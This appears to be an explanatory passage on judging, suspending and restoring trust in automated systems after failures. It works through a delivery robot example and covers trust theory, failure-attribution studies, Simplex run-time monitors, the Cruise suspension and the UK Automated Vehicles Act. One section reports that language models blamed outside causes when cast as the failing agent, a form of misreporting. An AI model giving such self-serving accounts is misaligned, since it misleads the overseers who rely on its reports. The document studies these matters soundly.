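| Morning of day 1 | Very good | Very good |
| Day 11, before setting out | Very bad | Very good |
| Day 11, after waiting at the lift | Not sent | Very bad |
| Morning of day 12 | Very good | Very bad until it learns of the repair |
| Day 13, after the update | Very good | Very good |

On day 11, the first robot predicts failure before it leaves the post room. The second sets out at 9:00 reporting confidence, but reassesses within a few minutes because it is not where its simulations predicted. The supervisor then has almost three hours to send a colleague with the parcel, whereas under a rule that counts missed deadlines, the supervisor would learn nothing until noon. This works only if the robot can represent the lift as broken. If its simulations assume that the lift always arrives within a minute, it will keep reassessing and reporting very good confidence.

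Both "very bad" reports are about that day's delivery, so they give the supervisor no reason to think that either robot has lost the ability to deliver when the lift works. The first robot's confidence returns on day 12 without a trial. The second robot's map may still show the lift as broken. If the supervisor follows that robot's report and keeps it in the post room, the robot will never reach the lift and find that it works, so somebody has to tell it about the repair.

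The reports on day 13 are the least reliable. If the simulations still imitate the old software, they predict how the robot behaved before the update. The past-experience factor should fall after a major update, but Israelsen and colleagues have no finished method for calculating it. The update may also have changed the self-assessment program, in which case the supervisor can no longer use the log of earlier reports to judge how reliable a "very good" is.

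## What a failure shows about ability

On day 11, the delivery robot missed its noon deadline because the lift was out of order. Under Troquard's rules, the robot loses its status. Wang and Singh's formula lowers belief in the robot from 0.72 to 0.56, while a certificate that assumes a working lift stays valid. Only the certificate's result depends on why the robot failed.

Falcone and Castelfranchi (2004) argue in *Trust Dynamics* that a supervisor must first work out what caused an outcome, since only some causes should change the supervisor's opinion of the system. They reject the idea that success always increases trust and failure always decreases it. Counting every failure against the system is cruder but has advantages, especially when nobody can be sure of the cause.

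### Ability, opportunity and willingness

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, treat trust as a set of beliefs about a particular task. The supervisor believes that the system can produce the result (competence) and that it will (disposition). Both beliefs concern causes inside the system. Another belief concerns opportunity, which depends on external conditions such as a working lift.

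They combine the strengths of these beliefs, each between 0 and 1, into a degree of trust:

$$\text{trust} = \text{opportunity} \times \text{ability} \times \text{disposition}.$$

Castelfranchi and Falcone object to reducing trust to a single probability because the same probability can reflect different faults. Suppose a supervisor gives each of two robots a 0.6 chance of completing a delivery. The first always has a working lift but gets lost on four trips in ten, so it needs a better map. The second never gets lost, but its lift is out of order four days in ten, so it needs a better lift.

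In people, disposition is mostly willingness, which includes both intending to do the task and persisting with it. A delivery robot has no will in that sense, but it can still be able to deliver a parcel and not do so, for example because its scheduling program puts another department's parcels first. Each kind of cause calls for a different response:

| What was missing | Example | Sensible response |
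|---|---|---|
| Ability | The robot cannot find the office | Repair or retrain the robot, or give the task to someone else |
| Opportunity | The lift is out of order | Repair the lift or arrange another way upstairs |
| Willingness | The scheduler puts other parcels first | Change the priorities |

People also respond differently to a failure of ability and a deliberate choice. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) examined how people judged a partner after a decision with bad consequences. Trust recovered on every aspect measured when the partner explained the decision as an error. If the partner instead explained it as a choice to accept a risk, only perceived ability recovered, and people continued to doubt the partner's benevolence and integrity. The results were similar for human and robot partners.

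Knowing the cause can change what a supervisor should conclude from a failure. Suppose that each morning there is a 2 per cent chance that the robot has developed a fault that prevents deliveries, and an independent 2 per cent chance that the lift is out of order. Nothing else can go wrong. If the robot misses noon and the supervisor knows nothing more, the chance that the robot is faulty is

$$\frac{0.02}{1-0.98^2} \approx 0.51.$$

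If the supervisor doesn't know whether the lift was working, the chance that the robot is faulty is about 0.5. If the supervisor then learns that the lift was out of order, the chance drops back to 0.02, because the broken lift fully explains the failure. If the lift was working, the robot must be faulty.

The same reasoning applies to successes. If a colleague carried the robot up the stairs, the parcel's arrival is no evidence that the robot can get upstairs alone.

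### Where the system ends and its surroundings begin

Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, turn this theory into formal logic. They define a conditional power, which a system has if its action will achieve the result whenever certain conditions hold. If $\kappa$ stands for those conditions, $\alpha$ for the action and $\phi$ for the result, the definition is

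$$\text{Henceforth}\,\big(\kappa \to \text{After}_{\alpha}\,\phi\big).$$

In their example, a seller can get a product to a buyer by posting it if the address is correct and the postal service is not on strike. For the delivery robot, the conditions $\kappa$ would include a working lift. The formula is false only if the conditions hold and the action fails to achieve the result, so a failure on a day when the lift is broken cannot contradict it.

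A supplier could protect any claim of ability by adding a condition to $\kappa$ after each failure, until the claim covered only the days when the robot delivered. The supervisor can prevent this by fixing the conditions before the first delivery.

Even with fixed conditions, one failure can have both internal and external causes. Castelfranchi and Falcone count the ability to recognise, use and create opportunities as part of what a supervisor trusts in the system itself. If the delivery robot waited at the broken lift for three hours without alerting anyone, the lift explains why the parcel did not go up, but the robot's failure to alert anyone is evidence that it cannot report problems. The supervisor may want to track that ability separately.

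Tests of language models raise the same issue. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes competence, the underlying capacity, from performance on a particular occasion. A model may fail a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs because it cannot answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to possible answers show the competence. A researcher studying reasoning should probably excuse that failure, but a supervisor whose other software can read only the required format should count it against the model, because producing that format is part of the job.

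### How control makes up for limited trust

A supervisor can use a system without trusting it completely. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's account, control can make up for limited trust. Control combines feedback on how the task is going with the power to intervene. In their view, a supervisor needs less trust in the system itself when its surroundings are safe and reliable, and can accept less monitoring when they trust the system strongly.

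Suppose the robot delivers 80 per cent of parcels by noon. If it sends an alert whenever it gets stuck, and a colleague can then deliver 90 per cent of the remaining parcels on time, the share that arrives by noon rises to $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.98$. The robot is no more able than before, but the supervisor can now rely on the robot and the colleague together.

Castelfranchi and Falcone think this still requires trust, since the supervisor now has to trust the alerts and the colleague. They also warn that supervisors who trust too little check too often, which wastes time and interferes with the work.

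### Why a supervisor might count every failure

The person waiting for the parcel needs it by noon, whatever the reason for a delay. If the lift breaks down once a month, the supervisor should expect about one late parcel a month. A simple count of failures includes those days, as does Troquard's deadline rule. A supervisor who excuses them all may give a perfect record to a robot whose parcels are often late. Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula avoids this mistake only if the supervisor includes opportunity when predicting the next delivery.

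Finding the cause can also be difficult. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the step to blame as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure, so an investigator has to judge which of many errors mattered. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) tested whether language models could do this from the logs of failed teams of AI agents. The best of three methods named the responsible agent correctly only about half the time. Newer models may do better, but a supervisor should check that they do before relying on their diagnoses.

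Whoever explains the failure may also benefit from a particular explanation. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions. Blaming outside factors repaired trust most effectively, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least effectively. A supplier that wants to keep its robots in use therefore has a reason to blame the lift, whether or not the lift was at fault.

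AI models may give biased explanations even when nobody has asked them to protect a supplier. *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 200 written accounts of failures that could plausibly be blamed on either the agent or outside causes. Each of six models received each account twice, once in the role of the agent that had failed and once in the role of an outside reviewer. In the accounts of two agents working together, the models blamed outside causes as the agent but blamed the agent as the reviewer in 23 to 31 per cent of cases. They made the opposite switch in only 3 to 10 per cent.

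These accounts had no correct answer by design, so they show inconsistency rather than error. Li and colleagues also tested models on questions where they could verify the cause of a failure. The cause was external if the model had not received the evidence it needed, and internal if it had the evidence but answered wrongly. Three standard models diagnosed between 34 and 53 per cent of cases correctly, depending on the model and the set of questions. A smaller model that they trained for the purpose did better, with 71 per cent correct on one set and 61 per cent on the other, but it still misjudged many failures.

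### When each rule costs less

The choice between the rules depends on the costs of the two errors. As before, $C_T$ is the cost of wrongly trusting a system and $C_R$ the cost of wrongly refusing one. Suppose the system is at fault in a share $u$ of its failures. A supervisor who withdraws the status after every failure never trusts a faulty system, but refuses a sound one whenever the cause was external. The average cost per failure is

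$$(1-u)\,C_R.$$

A supervisor who sorts failures by cause first pays $k$ for an investigation. Let $e$ be the chance that the investigation excuses a system that is at fault, and $w$ the chance that it blames one that is not. The average cost is then

$$k + u\,e\,C_T + (1-u)\,w\,C_R.$$

Suppose the robot is at fault in one failure in five, an investigation costs 5 euros, and wrongly refusing the robot costs 25 euros in staff time. The cheaper rule then depends on the stakes and on the quality of the investigation:

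| Cost of wrongly trusting the robot | Investigation errs in either direction | Cost of counting every failure | Cost of sorting by cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 10% of the time | 20 euros | 9 euros |
| 10,000 euros | 10% of the time | 20 euros | 207 euros |
| 100 euros | 50% of the time | 20 euros | 25 euros |

Sorting failures by cause works well when the supervisor can find the cause cheaply and reliably and a mistake would do little harm. Counting every failure is safer when a mistake could be disastrous or the only explanation comes from the supplier. If wrongly trusting the robot would do 10,000 euros of damage, but a colleague can step in and limit it to 100, sorting becomes cheaper again, as long as the colleague's time costs less than the 11 euros it saves.

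By this reasoning, the supervisor should excuse the delivery robot's failure on day 11. The building's records can show that the lift was out of order, the supplier doesn't control those records, and a late parcel does limited harm. The failure should still count towards the share of parcels that arrive late, which the supervisor needs for planning.

Sorting also helps when conditions change. At the end of day 11, a plain count gives the robot ten successes in eleven attempts, and leaving out the day with the broken lift gives ten in ten. If the supervisor then moves the robot to a building with no upper floors, the second figure is a better guide to how it will do there. The plain count is the better forecast if the robot stays where it is and nobody can check the lift in advance.

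*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the delivery company Meituan sorts its customer-service agent's failures by cause. A separate AI model inspects the agent's conversations around the clock and looks for the cause of each confirmed failure. If the agent's own model made the error, Meituan uses the conversation to train it. If the fault lay in the written instructions, the tools or the surrounding software, the people responsible for that part repair it. Meituan judges each conversation against the company policy in force at the time, so a later change in policy does not turn a correct answer into a failure.

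Over five rounds of training, the agent's rate of bad cases fell from 6.42 to 1.97 per cent. Jiang and colleagues compared training methods but did not test the system without the sorting, so the sorting may not have caused the improvement. The design still addresses part of the excuse problem, because the model being judged does not write its own diagnosis.

### How people react to failures

Human supervisors may not follow either rule. Three preregistered experiments from 2026 measured how people change their reliance on a system after watching it succeed or fail.

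Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence. Violette and colleagues combined the two answers into a score from −5, for great confidence in the coin, to +5, for great confidence in the robot. They then measured how the score changed after the first video:

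| What the first video showed | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| The robot pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
| The robot froze | −2.46 |
| The robot put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| The robot threw away a stapler | −0.67 |
| The robot threw away a reusable flask | +0.19 |
| The robot succeeded | +1.31 |

The evidence that the type of failure matters was weak after correction for multiple tests (corrected p = 0.068). The effect of eventual success was much clearer. The score rose by 1.12 on average when the first video ended in success, with or without an earlier failure, and fell by 1.64 when it ended in failure, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations.

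People's reactions did not always match the harm done. Throwing away somebody's flask is arguably worse than failing to pick up a bottle, but it did not lower confidence, and 42 per cent of those who saw it judged the task a success. Some participants thought the robot with the marker had disobeyed rather than lacked the ability. Castelfranchi and Falcone draw a similar distinction between willingness and competence. None of the videos showed a failure with an outside cause, so the experiment did not test whether people would excuse one.

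In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people react more strongly to failures on easy tasks. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

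A risk-neutral bidder who expected the same success rates to continue would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The participants' bids were lower but fell much less as errors increased. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so some of their caution may have reflected doubts about their own skill. Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.161). A supervisor might reasonably have drawn different conclusions from the two patterns, since a tool that fails only on hard diagrams is still safe to use for easy ones.

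In the third experiment, reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) examined how people extend their opinion of a system from one task to another. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated AI assistant that was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel planning and 90 per cent on questions about pictures. They did ten trials of each task, in varying order, and after each trial estimated the chance that the assistant would get the next one right.

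Participants who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher, or about 4 in an alternative analysis. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational because they consider the tasks unrelated. That seems too strict, because the same assistant did all three tasks, and skill at one may be some evidence of skill at another. Part of the link may also reflect participants' existing optimism about AI. But the carry-over is a problem for a supervisor who wants to decide task by task whether a system is able, because a good record on deliveries can make people expect too much of the same robot at sorting mail.

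Within each task, participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. For the delivery robot, Laplace's rule lowers the expected success rate from 92 to 85 per cent after the failure on day 11. Someone who updated half as much would lower it by less than 4 points. Participants with more confidence in the assistant were also more likely to let it answer for them.

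A long record of success may not limit the loss of trust after a failure as much as it should. A statistical estimate of ability would normally fall less after a longer run of successes. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a driving experiment, trust in the automation fell by an average of 31 per cent after an early failure and 35 per cent after a late one, though the sample was small and the difference was not significant.

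Features that have little to do with ability also affect people's judgement. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025), participants trusted an attentive robot with low competence about as much as highly competent ones, and followed its wrong recommendations just as often. A supervisor who excuses failures based on personal impressions may therefore favour the most likeable system. A written list of acceptable causes of failure, with the evidence required for each, would reduce that risk.

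### Evidence that could settle the question

None of these experiments compared the two rules by their results. One useful test would be to check how systems perform after an excused failure. Suppose a company runs many delivery robots and excuses any failure that it attributes to a broken lift. Once the lifts are working again, those robots should fail no more often than similar robots that had no recent failure. If they do fail more often, some of the excused failures were due to faults in the robots.

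If the normal failure rate is 5 per cent and the excused robots fail 10 per cent of the time, the company would need about 430 trips in each group for this test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A supplier with a large fleet could collect that much data, but a supervisor with one robot could not.

In a stronger test, researchers would randomly assign supervisors either to count every failure or to sort failures by cause. They would plant faults in some robots and obstacles in some buildings, so that they knew the true cause of each failure. They would add up the cost of late parcels, needless withdrawals and investigations under each rule. In half of the cases, a supplier who loses money when a robot comes off the list would explain the failure, to show how much of the benefit of sorting remains when someone has a reason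 to make excuses. Withdrawn robots would have to keep making trial deliveries so that the researchers could find out which of them had been able all along.

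## When a withdrawn ability should be restored

Suppose a strict supervisor takes the delivery robot off the list when it misses noon on day 11. The lift is working again the next morning. The supervisor could restore the robot's status under any of four rules:

| Rule | When the robot regains its status | How the rule can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The next success restores it | After the delivery on day 12 | The success may be lucky, or the robot may never get the chance |
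| The supervisor decides | Whenever the supervisor says so | The supervisor may have a bad reason, or forget |
| A set amount of fresh evidence restores it, such as nine deliveries in a row | Day 20 at the earliest | Nine may be far too few or far too many |
| Repair of the cause restores it | On the morning of day 12 | The diagnosis may be wrong, or the repair may break something else |

Troquard's logic contains the first two rules, and the third needs only a stricter definition of a confirmation. The fourth rule suits a supervisor who sorts failures by cause.

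### How much a success proves after a failure

Suppose the lift had been working on day 11 and nobody knows why the robot was late. The supervisor thinks it equally likely that the robot has developed a fault or that it is sound and had bad luck. A sound robot completes 98 per cent of its trips. If a faulty one completes a share $q$, then after $n$ successes in a row the chance that the robot is faulty is

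$$\frac{q^n}{q^n + 0.98^n}.$$

If the fault prevents every delivery, $q$ is zero and a single success rules it out. If the fault causes three trips in ten to fail, one success lowers the chance that it is present only from 50 to 42 per cent, and it takes nine successes to get below 5 per cent. If it causes one trip in twenty to fail, it takes 95. One success is therefore enough to rule out a dead motor, but ruling out a loose cable takes many more, so no fixed number of trips suits both.

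A supervisor who knows the cause knows what to test. If low sun blinds the robot's camera at nine in the morning, a few deliveries on sunny mornings are a good test of a new lens, whereas 95 afternoon deliveries don't test it. A repair and fresh evidence together are therefore a better reason to restore the ability than either alone. The exception is when the cause lies outside the robot, as with the broken lift, because repairing it calls for no new evidence about the robot.

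A supervisor's decision is most useful when it adds information like this. It is weakest when the only new information is the system's own assurance, as when Troquard's manager accepted the bookseller's word.

### The trap of no further trials

A robot that is off the list gets no parcels, so it has no chance to succeed. If only success can restore its status, the withdrawal is permanent, however good the robot is. A rule that requires nine successes has the same flaw.

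*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem in early safety designs, which disabled a control program after one dangerous command and left it disabled until a person turned it back on. This is safe, but the system has to run without its best program until then.

The usual remedy is a supervised trial, in which a colleague walks beside the robot while it works. This can be worthwhile even if the robot is probably faulty. Suppose a human delivery costs 5 euros more than a robot delivery, so keeping a sound robot off the list wastes 1,250 euros over a year of 250 working days. A trial of nine accompanied trips at 10 euros each costs 90 euros. The expected savings over the year exceed that cost if the robot has more than about a 7 per cent chance of being sound, provided the colleague can prevent any serious harm. A badly faulty robot will also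 tend to fail early, so its trial will cost less.

The colleague has to let the robot try, though. If the colleague takes over whenever the robot hesitates, the trial won't show whether the robot can do the task. The supervisor should decide beforehand which situations call for intervention and which the robot should have time to resolve on its own.

A less risky kind of trial is shadow mode, in which the barred program works out what it would do while another program does the job. Engineers use it in systems that automatically switch control back and forth between programs.

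### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance means monitoring a system while it operates and switching to a safe fallback when necessary. A common design, the Simplex architecture, pairs an advanced controller that performs well but hasn't been proved safe with a simpler one that performs less well but has been verified to keep the system safe. A monitor selects which controller is in charge. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the aircraft system Auto GCAS, whose fallback controller performs one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull.

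The trusted controller can keep the system safe only if it takes over in time. For example, braking can't prevent a crash when a car is a metre from a wall at full speed. The monitor therefore has to switch to the trusted controller while the system is still in the recoverable region, the set of situations from which that controller can guarantee safety.

### A rover and an obstacle

Phan and colleagues simulated a small rover that drives to a target between obstacles. Its top speed is 0.8 metres per second and its maximum braking is 1.6 metres per second squared, so from top speed it needs

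$$\frac{0.8^2}{2\times 1.6} = 0.2 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. The designers also want it to stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and they allow 0.01 metres for gaps between its sensors. The monitor checks every tenth of a second. At top speed, it takes control away from the advanced controller if the next command would bring an obstacle closer than

$$0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.41 \text{ metres}.$$

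It gives control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least

$$5 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.41 = 0.81 \text{ metres}$$

away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance that the rover covers in five steps at top speed.

If the monitor used 0.41 metres as the threshold for both taking control away and returning it, it could return control at 0.42 metres and have to take it away again at once. The rover might spend a long time near the obstacle while its controllers alternated. With the wider margin, the advanced controller can issue commands for at least half a second before the monitor has to take control away again, even if the rover drives straight at the obstacle.

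The return condition is also stricter because it has to cover any speed the advanced controller might then use. The monitor takes control away based on the rover's current speed. At half speed, the braking distance is only 0.05 metres, so the limit falls to 0.26 metres. To give control back, the monitor assumes top speed and so still requires 0.81 metres.

### General conditions for switching back

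Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, a framework for programming robots, state such conditions for systems in general. Let the monitor run every $\Delta$ seconds. The designer defines a set of safe states and, inside it, a smaller set of "safer" states. The monitor then follows two rules:

- If the advanced controller is in charge and any possible commands could take the system out of the safe set within $2\Delta$, switch to the trusted controller.
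- If the trusted controller is in charge and the system is in the safer set, switch back.

The monitor looks two periods ahead because one may pass before its next check, and the trusted controller needs time to act after that.

For these rules to work, the designer has to establish three things:

1. From any safe state, the trusted controller keeps the system safe indefinitely.
2. From any safer state, no commands from any controller can take the system out of the safe set within $2\Delta$.
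3. From any safe state, the trusted controller eventually brings the system into the safer set and keeps it there for at least $\Delta$, long enough for the monitor to notice.

Desai and colleagues prove that the system never leaves the safe set if the first two conditions hold and the controllers run at least as often as the monitor. The third condition keeps the system from getting stuck under the trusted controller, but adds nothing to safety. It guarantees that the advanced controller will regain control, because the trusted controller itself brings about the conditions for switching back. They also start every system under the trusted controller, so the advanced controller has to wait for a safer state before it first takes control.

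Designers can choose the margin in other ways. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, give each robot in a group a safety score and calculate $\lambda$, the most the score could fall in one step. The monitor switches away when the score is below $\lambda$ and switches back only when the score is above $m\lambda$, where $m > 1$.

A fixed waiting period is simpler. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for a parcel robot that has to stay within a metre of its planned path on a pavement. After the robot switches to its trusted controller, that controller stays in charge for a minimum time. A later version, in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues,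 2026), drops the waiting period. It returns control to the other controller once the robot is well inside a region around the path where it has been proved stable. This seems a better rule for supervisors too. A system may be no more able to do a task after a month's suspension than before it, so the supervisor should say what has to be true for the suspension to end.

### What switching back does not show

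None of these conditions requires the advanced controller to have improved. Desai and colleagues treat it as a black box, and their proof holds however badly it behaves, as long as its commands belong to the set they assumed. A rover that nearly hit one obstacle gets its advanced controller back in open space and may make the same mistake at the next obstacle. The monitor restores permission to drive because the rover's position has changed, without assessing the controller's ability.

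That is reasonable when a trusted controller will catch the next mistake. The office robot has only a partial equivalent, since stopping to call a colleague would prevent most accidents but make it miss the noon deadline. A supervisor who wants parcels to arrive on time needs evidence about the robot as well as a safe fallback.

Phan and colleagues add a way to improve the advanced controller, a neural network, while it is not in control. The network runs in shadow mode, and the program simulates what would have happened if the rover had followed each of its commands. Further training heavily penalizes dangerous commands. The monitor stepped in on 456 of 10,000 simulated trips, which led to about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues tested the network without the monitor, from the same 1,000 starting positions, before and after this training. Trips with a dangerous command fell from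 100 to 8, and trips that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

They also describe a return condition that does test the controller. In their simulation of an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes, the monitor predicts the advanced controller's behavior by simulating it for some time ahead. It returns control only if the advanced controller would give no dangerous dose in that period. This precaution makes sense here because insulin can't be removed once it has been given, and the trusted controller can only turn the pump off.

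Shadow mode is a limited trial because the barred program faces only the situations that the other program gets into, and its own choices might have led to worse ones. The results also depend on the simulation. For an office robot, shadow mode could show whether a new program would pick the right corridor, but a supervisor would still want to see the program open a door.

### California's suspension of Cruise

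Regulators face the same questions with more at stake. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise in San Francisco struck and trapped a pedestrian whom another driver had just hit. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service. The Robot Report quoted the department's finding that the cars "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" in incidents involving a pedestrian.

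The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists several legal grounds for the suspension, including that the cars' performance showed they were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to *Cruise Shuts Down Self Driving Cars Due to California Safety Concerns*, the department said Cruise had at first failed to provide a complete video of the collision, while Cruise said it had shared the material promptly.

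These two grounds require different evidence. Further testing of improved software might show that the cars now respond properly to an injured pedestrian, but it would not show that the company will report the next collision in full. A regulator that restored the permits on driving results alone would address only one of its two reasons for withdrawing them.

The suspension had no set length. The department gave Cruise a list of steps for reinstatement and said it would not approve it until Cruise had completed them to the department's satisfaction. Reinstatement therefore required both new evidence and a supervisor's decision, with the burden of proof on the company. The public statement does not list the steps, so outsiders could not tell what would be enough.

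The department let Cruise keep its permit to test with a safety driver, so the company could continue collecting evidence. But ordinary test driving would rarely reproduce a collision like the one in October, so the most relevant evidence would probably have to come from staged tests and simulations. Cruise had five days to appeal but instead paused its driverless operations across the United States.

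### Britain's powers to suspend and withdraw

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out powers of this kind in advance. A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" if its makers intend it to drive itself and it can do so safely and legally in stated places and circumstances. The Secretary of State, the responsible minister, can then authorise it.

The minister can suspend, change or withdraw an authorisation without the company's agreement on any of three grounds:

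- The vehicle or company has not met a requirement of the authorisation.
- The vehicle has committed a traffic infraction.
- The vehicle no longer passes the test in all the places and circumstances that the authorisation covers.

One infraction is enough, as one failure is in Troquard's examples, but the minister may decide to do nothing about it.

The minister can withdraw an authorisation only if satisfied that a ground exists, but can suspend one on suspicion if he or she intends to investigate. The suspension must end when the investigation does, apart from any time the minister needs to act on the findings. If the investigation finds nothing, the company gets its authorisation back without having to prove anything, whereas in California Cruise had to satisfy the department first. The British rule protects companies from unfounded suspicion, but it gives the public less protection than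 the Californian rule when the evidence is unclear.

Once the minister is satisfied that there is a ground for suspension, the minister can suspend an authorisation indefinitely. The minister can lift the suspension at any time, and the Act does not say what evidence this requires. The rule for changing an authorisation is stricter, because the minister must be able to grant the changed version as a new authorisation. For example, if a car drives badly at night, the minister could limit it to daytime, but only if it passes the test for daytime driving.

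The UK Parliament also provided for appeals. If a tribunal finds that the infraction never happened, or that the minister's conclusion rested on a mistake of fact, it can order the minister to undo the decision. None of the four rules covers withdrawals made in error, and an office supervisor needs a similar rule. If a missed delivery was logged against the wrong robot, the supervisor should correct the log and restore that robot's status without requiring any new trips.

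Nobody had been able to use these powers by September 2026, because the minister cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. On 10 September, ITS UK, a transport technology association, was still commenting on a draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

### When an update reopens the question

A supervisor can also come to doubt an ability without any failure, as with the software update on day 13. Under Troquard's axioms, the robot keeps its status by default. Supervisors need this default only because their checks are slow and expensive. A Simplex monitor doesn't need it because it checks again every fraction of a second. In the 2026 system for the parcel robot, a check took 0.028 milliseconds on average.

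Even a helpful update can make some things worse, which is a reason to check the system again afterwards. Phan and colleagues also tested their rover's network partway through its retraining. After 20,000 updates, trips with a dangerous command had fallen from 100 to 79, but trips that ran out of time had risen from 35 to 49. A supervisor who looked only at safety would have approved this version, even though the old one might have been better for deliveries due by noon.

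But if every update cancelled the whole record, a frequently updated robot would never build a long enough one. At one delivery per working day, a robot updated monthly would complete only about 21 deliveries before its record restarted, far short of the 59 needed to rule out a failure rate of one in 20. Suppliers would also have a reason to hold back useful repairs.

A workable rule is to ask which parts of the earlier evidence depended on what has changed:

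| Change | Do earlier deliveries still count? | Who should show what |
|---|---|---|
| New wording on the robot's screen | Yes | The supplier states exactly what changed |
| New route-planning program | Only as evidence about the other parts | The supplier repeats the planning tests, and the supervisor has a colleague accompany a few trips |
| Retrained camera network | Very little | The supplier compares both versions on the same tests, and the supervisor runs new trials |
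| New furniture in one corridor | Yes, on other routes | The supervisor checks that the robot can get past it |

Whoever makes a change should normally have to show its effects, since they know most about it. The British Act follows this principle by making a company generally responsible for ensuring that each authorised vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. Its sections on authorisation contain no special rule for software updates. But suppliers may be tempted to describe a large change as a small one, so the supervisor should make at least one check that doesn't depend on the supplier's word.

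Changes in the surroundings are easier to judge if the original evidence came with stated limits. For the parcel robot, Jäger and colleagues worked out in advance how far it could stray from its path and still recover, for each of several ranges of bend. As the robot drives, the monitor looks up the results for the bends ahead. The guarantee therefore extends to a new path as long as none of its bends is sharper than those they analysed.

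Some changes will not have been anticipated. To catch these, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, propose a detector that flags inputs unlike those in a system's training data. The system may still handle an unfamiliar input well, so a second program shows a human operator how it is responding, and the operator decides whether to interrupt it, let it continue or switch to a cautious fallback. They have not tested the design, and it suits only work that leaves time for a person to think. For example, a delivery robot that finds the lobby full of scaffolding could usually wait a minute for the operator's decision.

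On day 13, the supervisor should first ask the supplier what the update changed. If it affected how the robot finds its way or moves, a colleague can accompany the robot on its next few trips. If those trips go badly, reinstalling the old version may be the quickest remedy, because the eleven successful deliveries are still evidence about that version.
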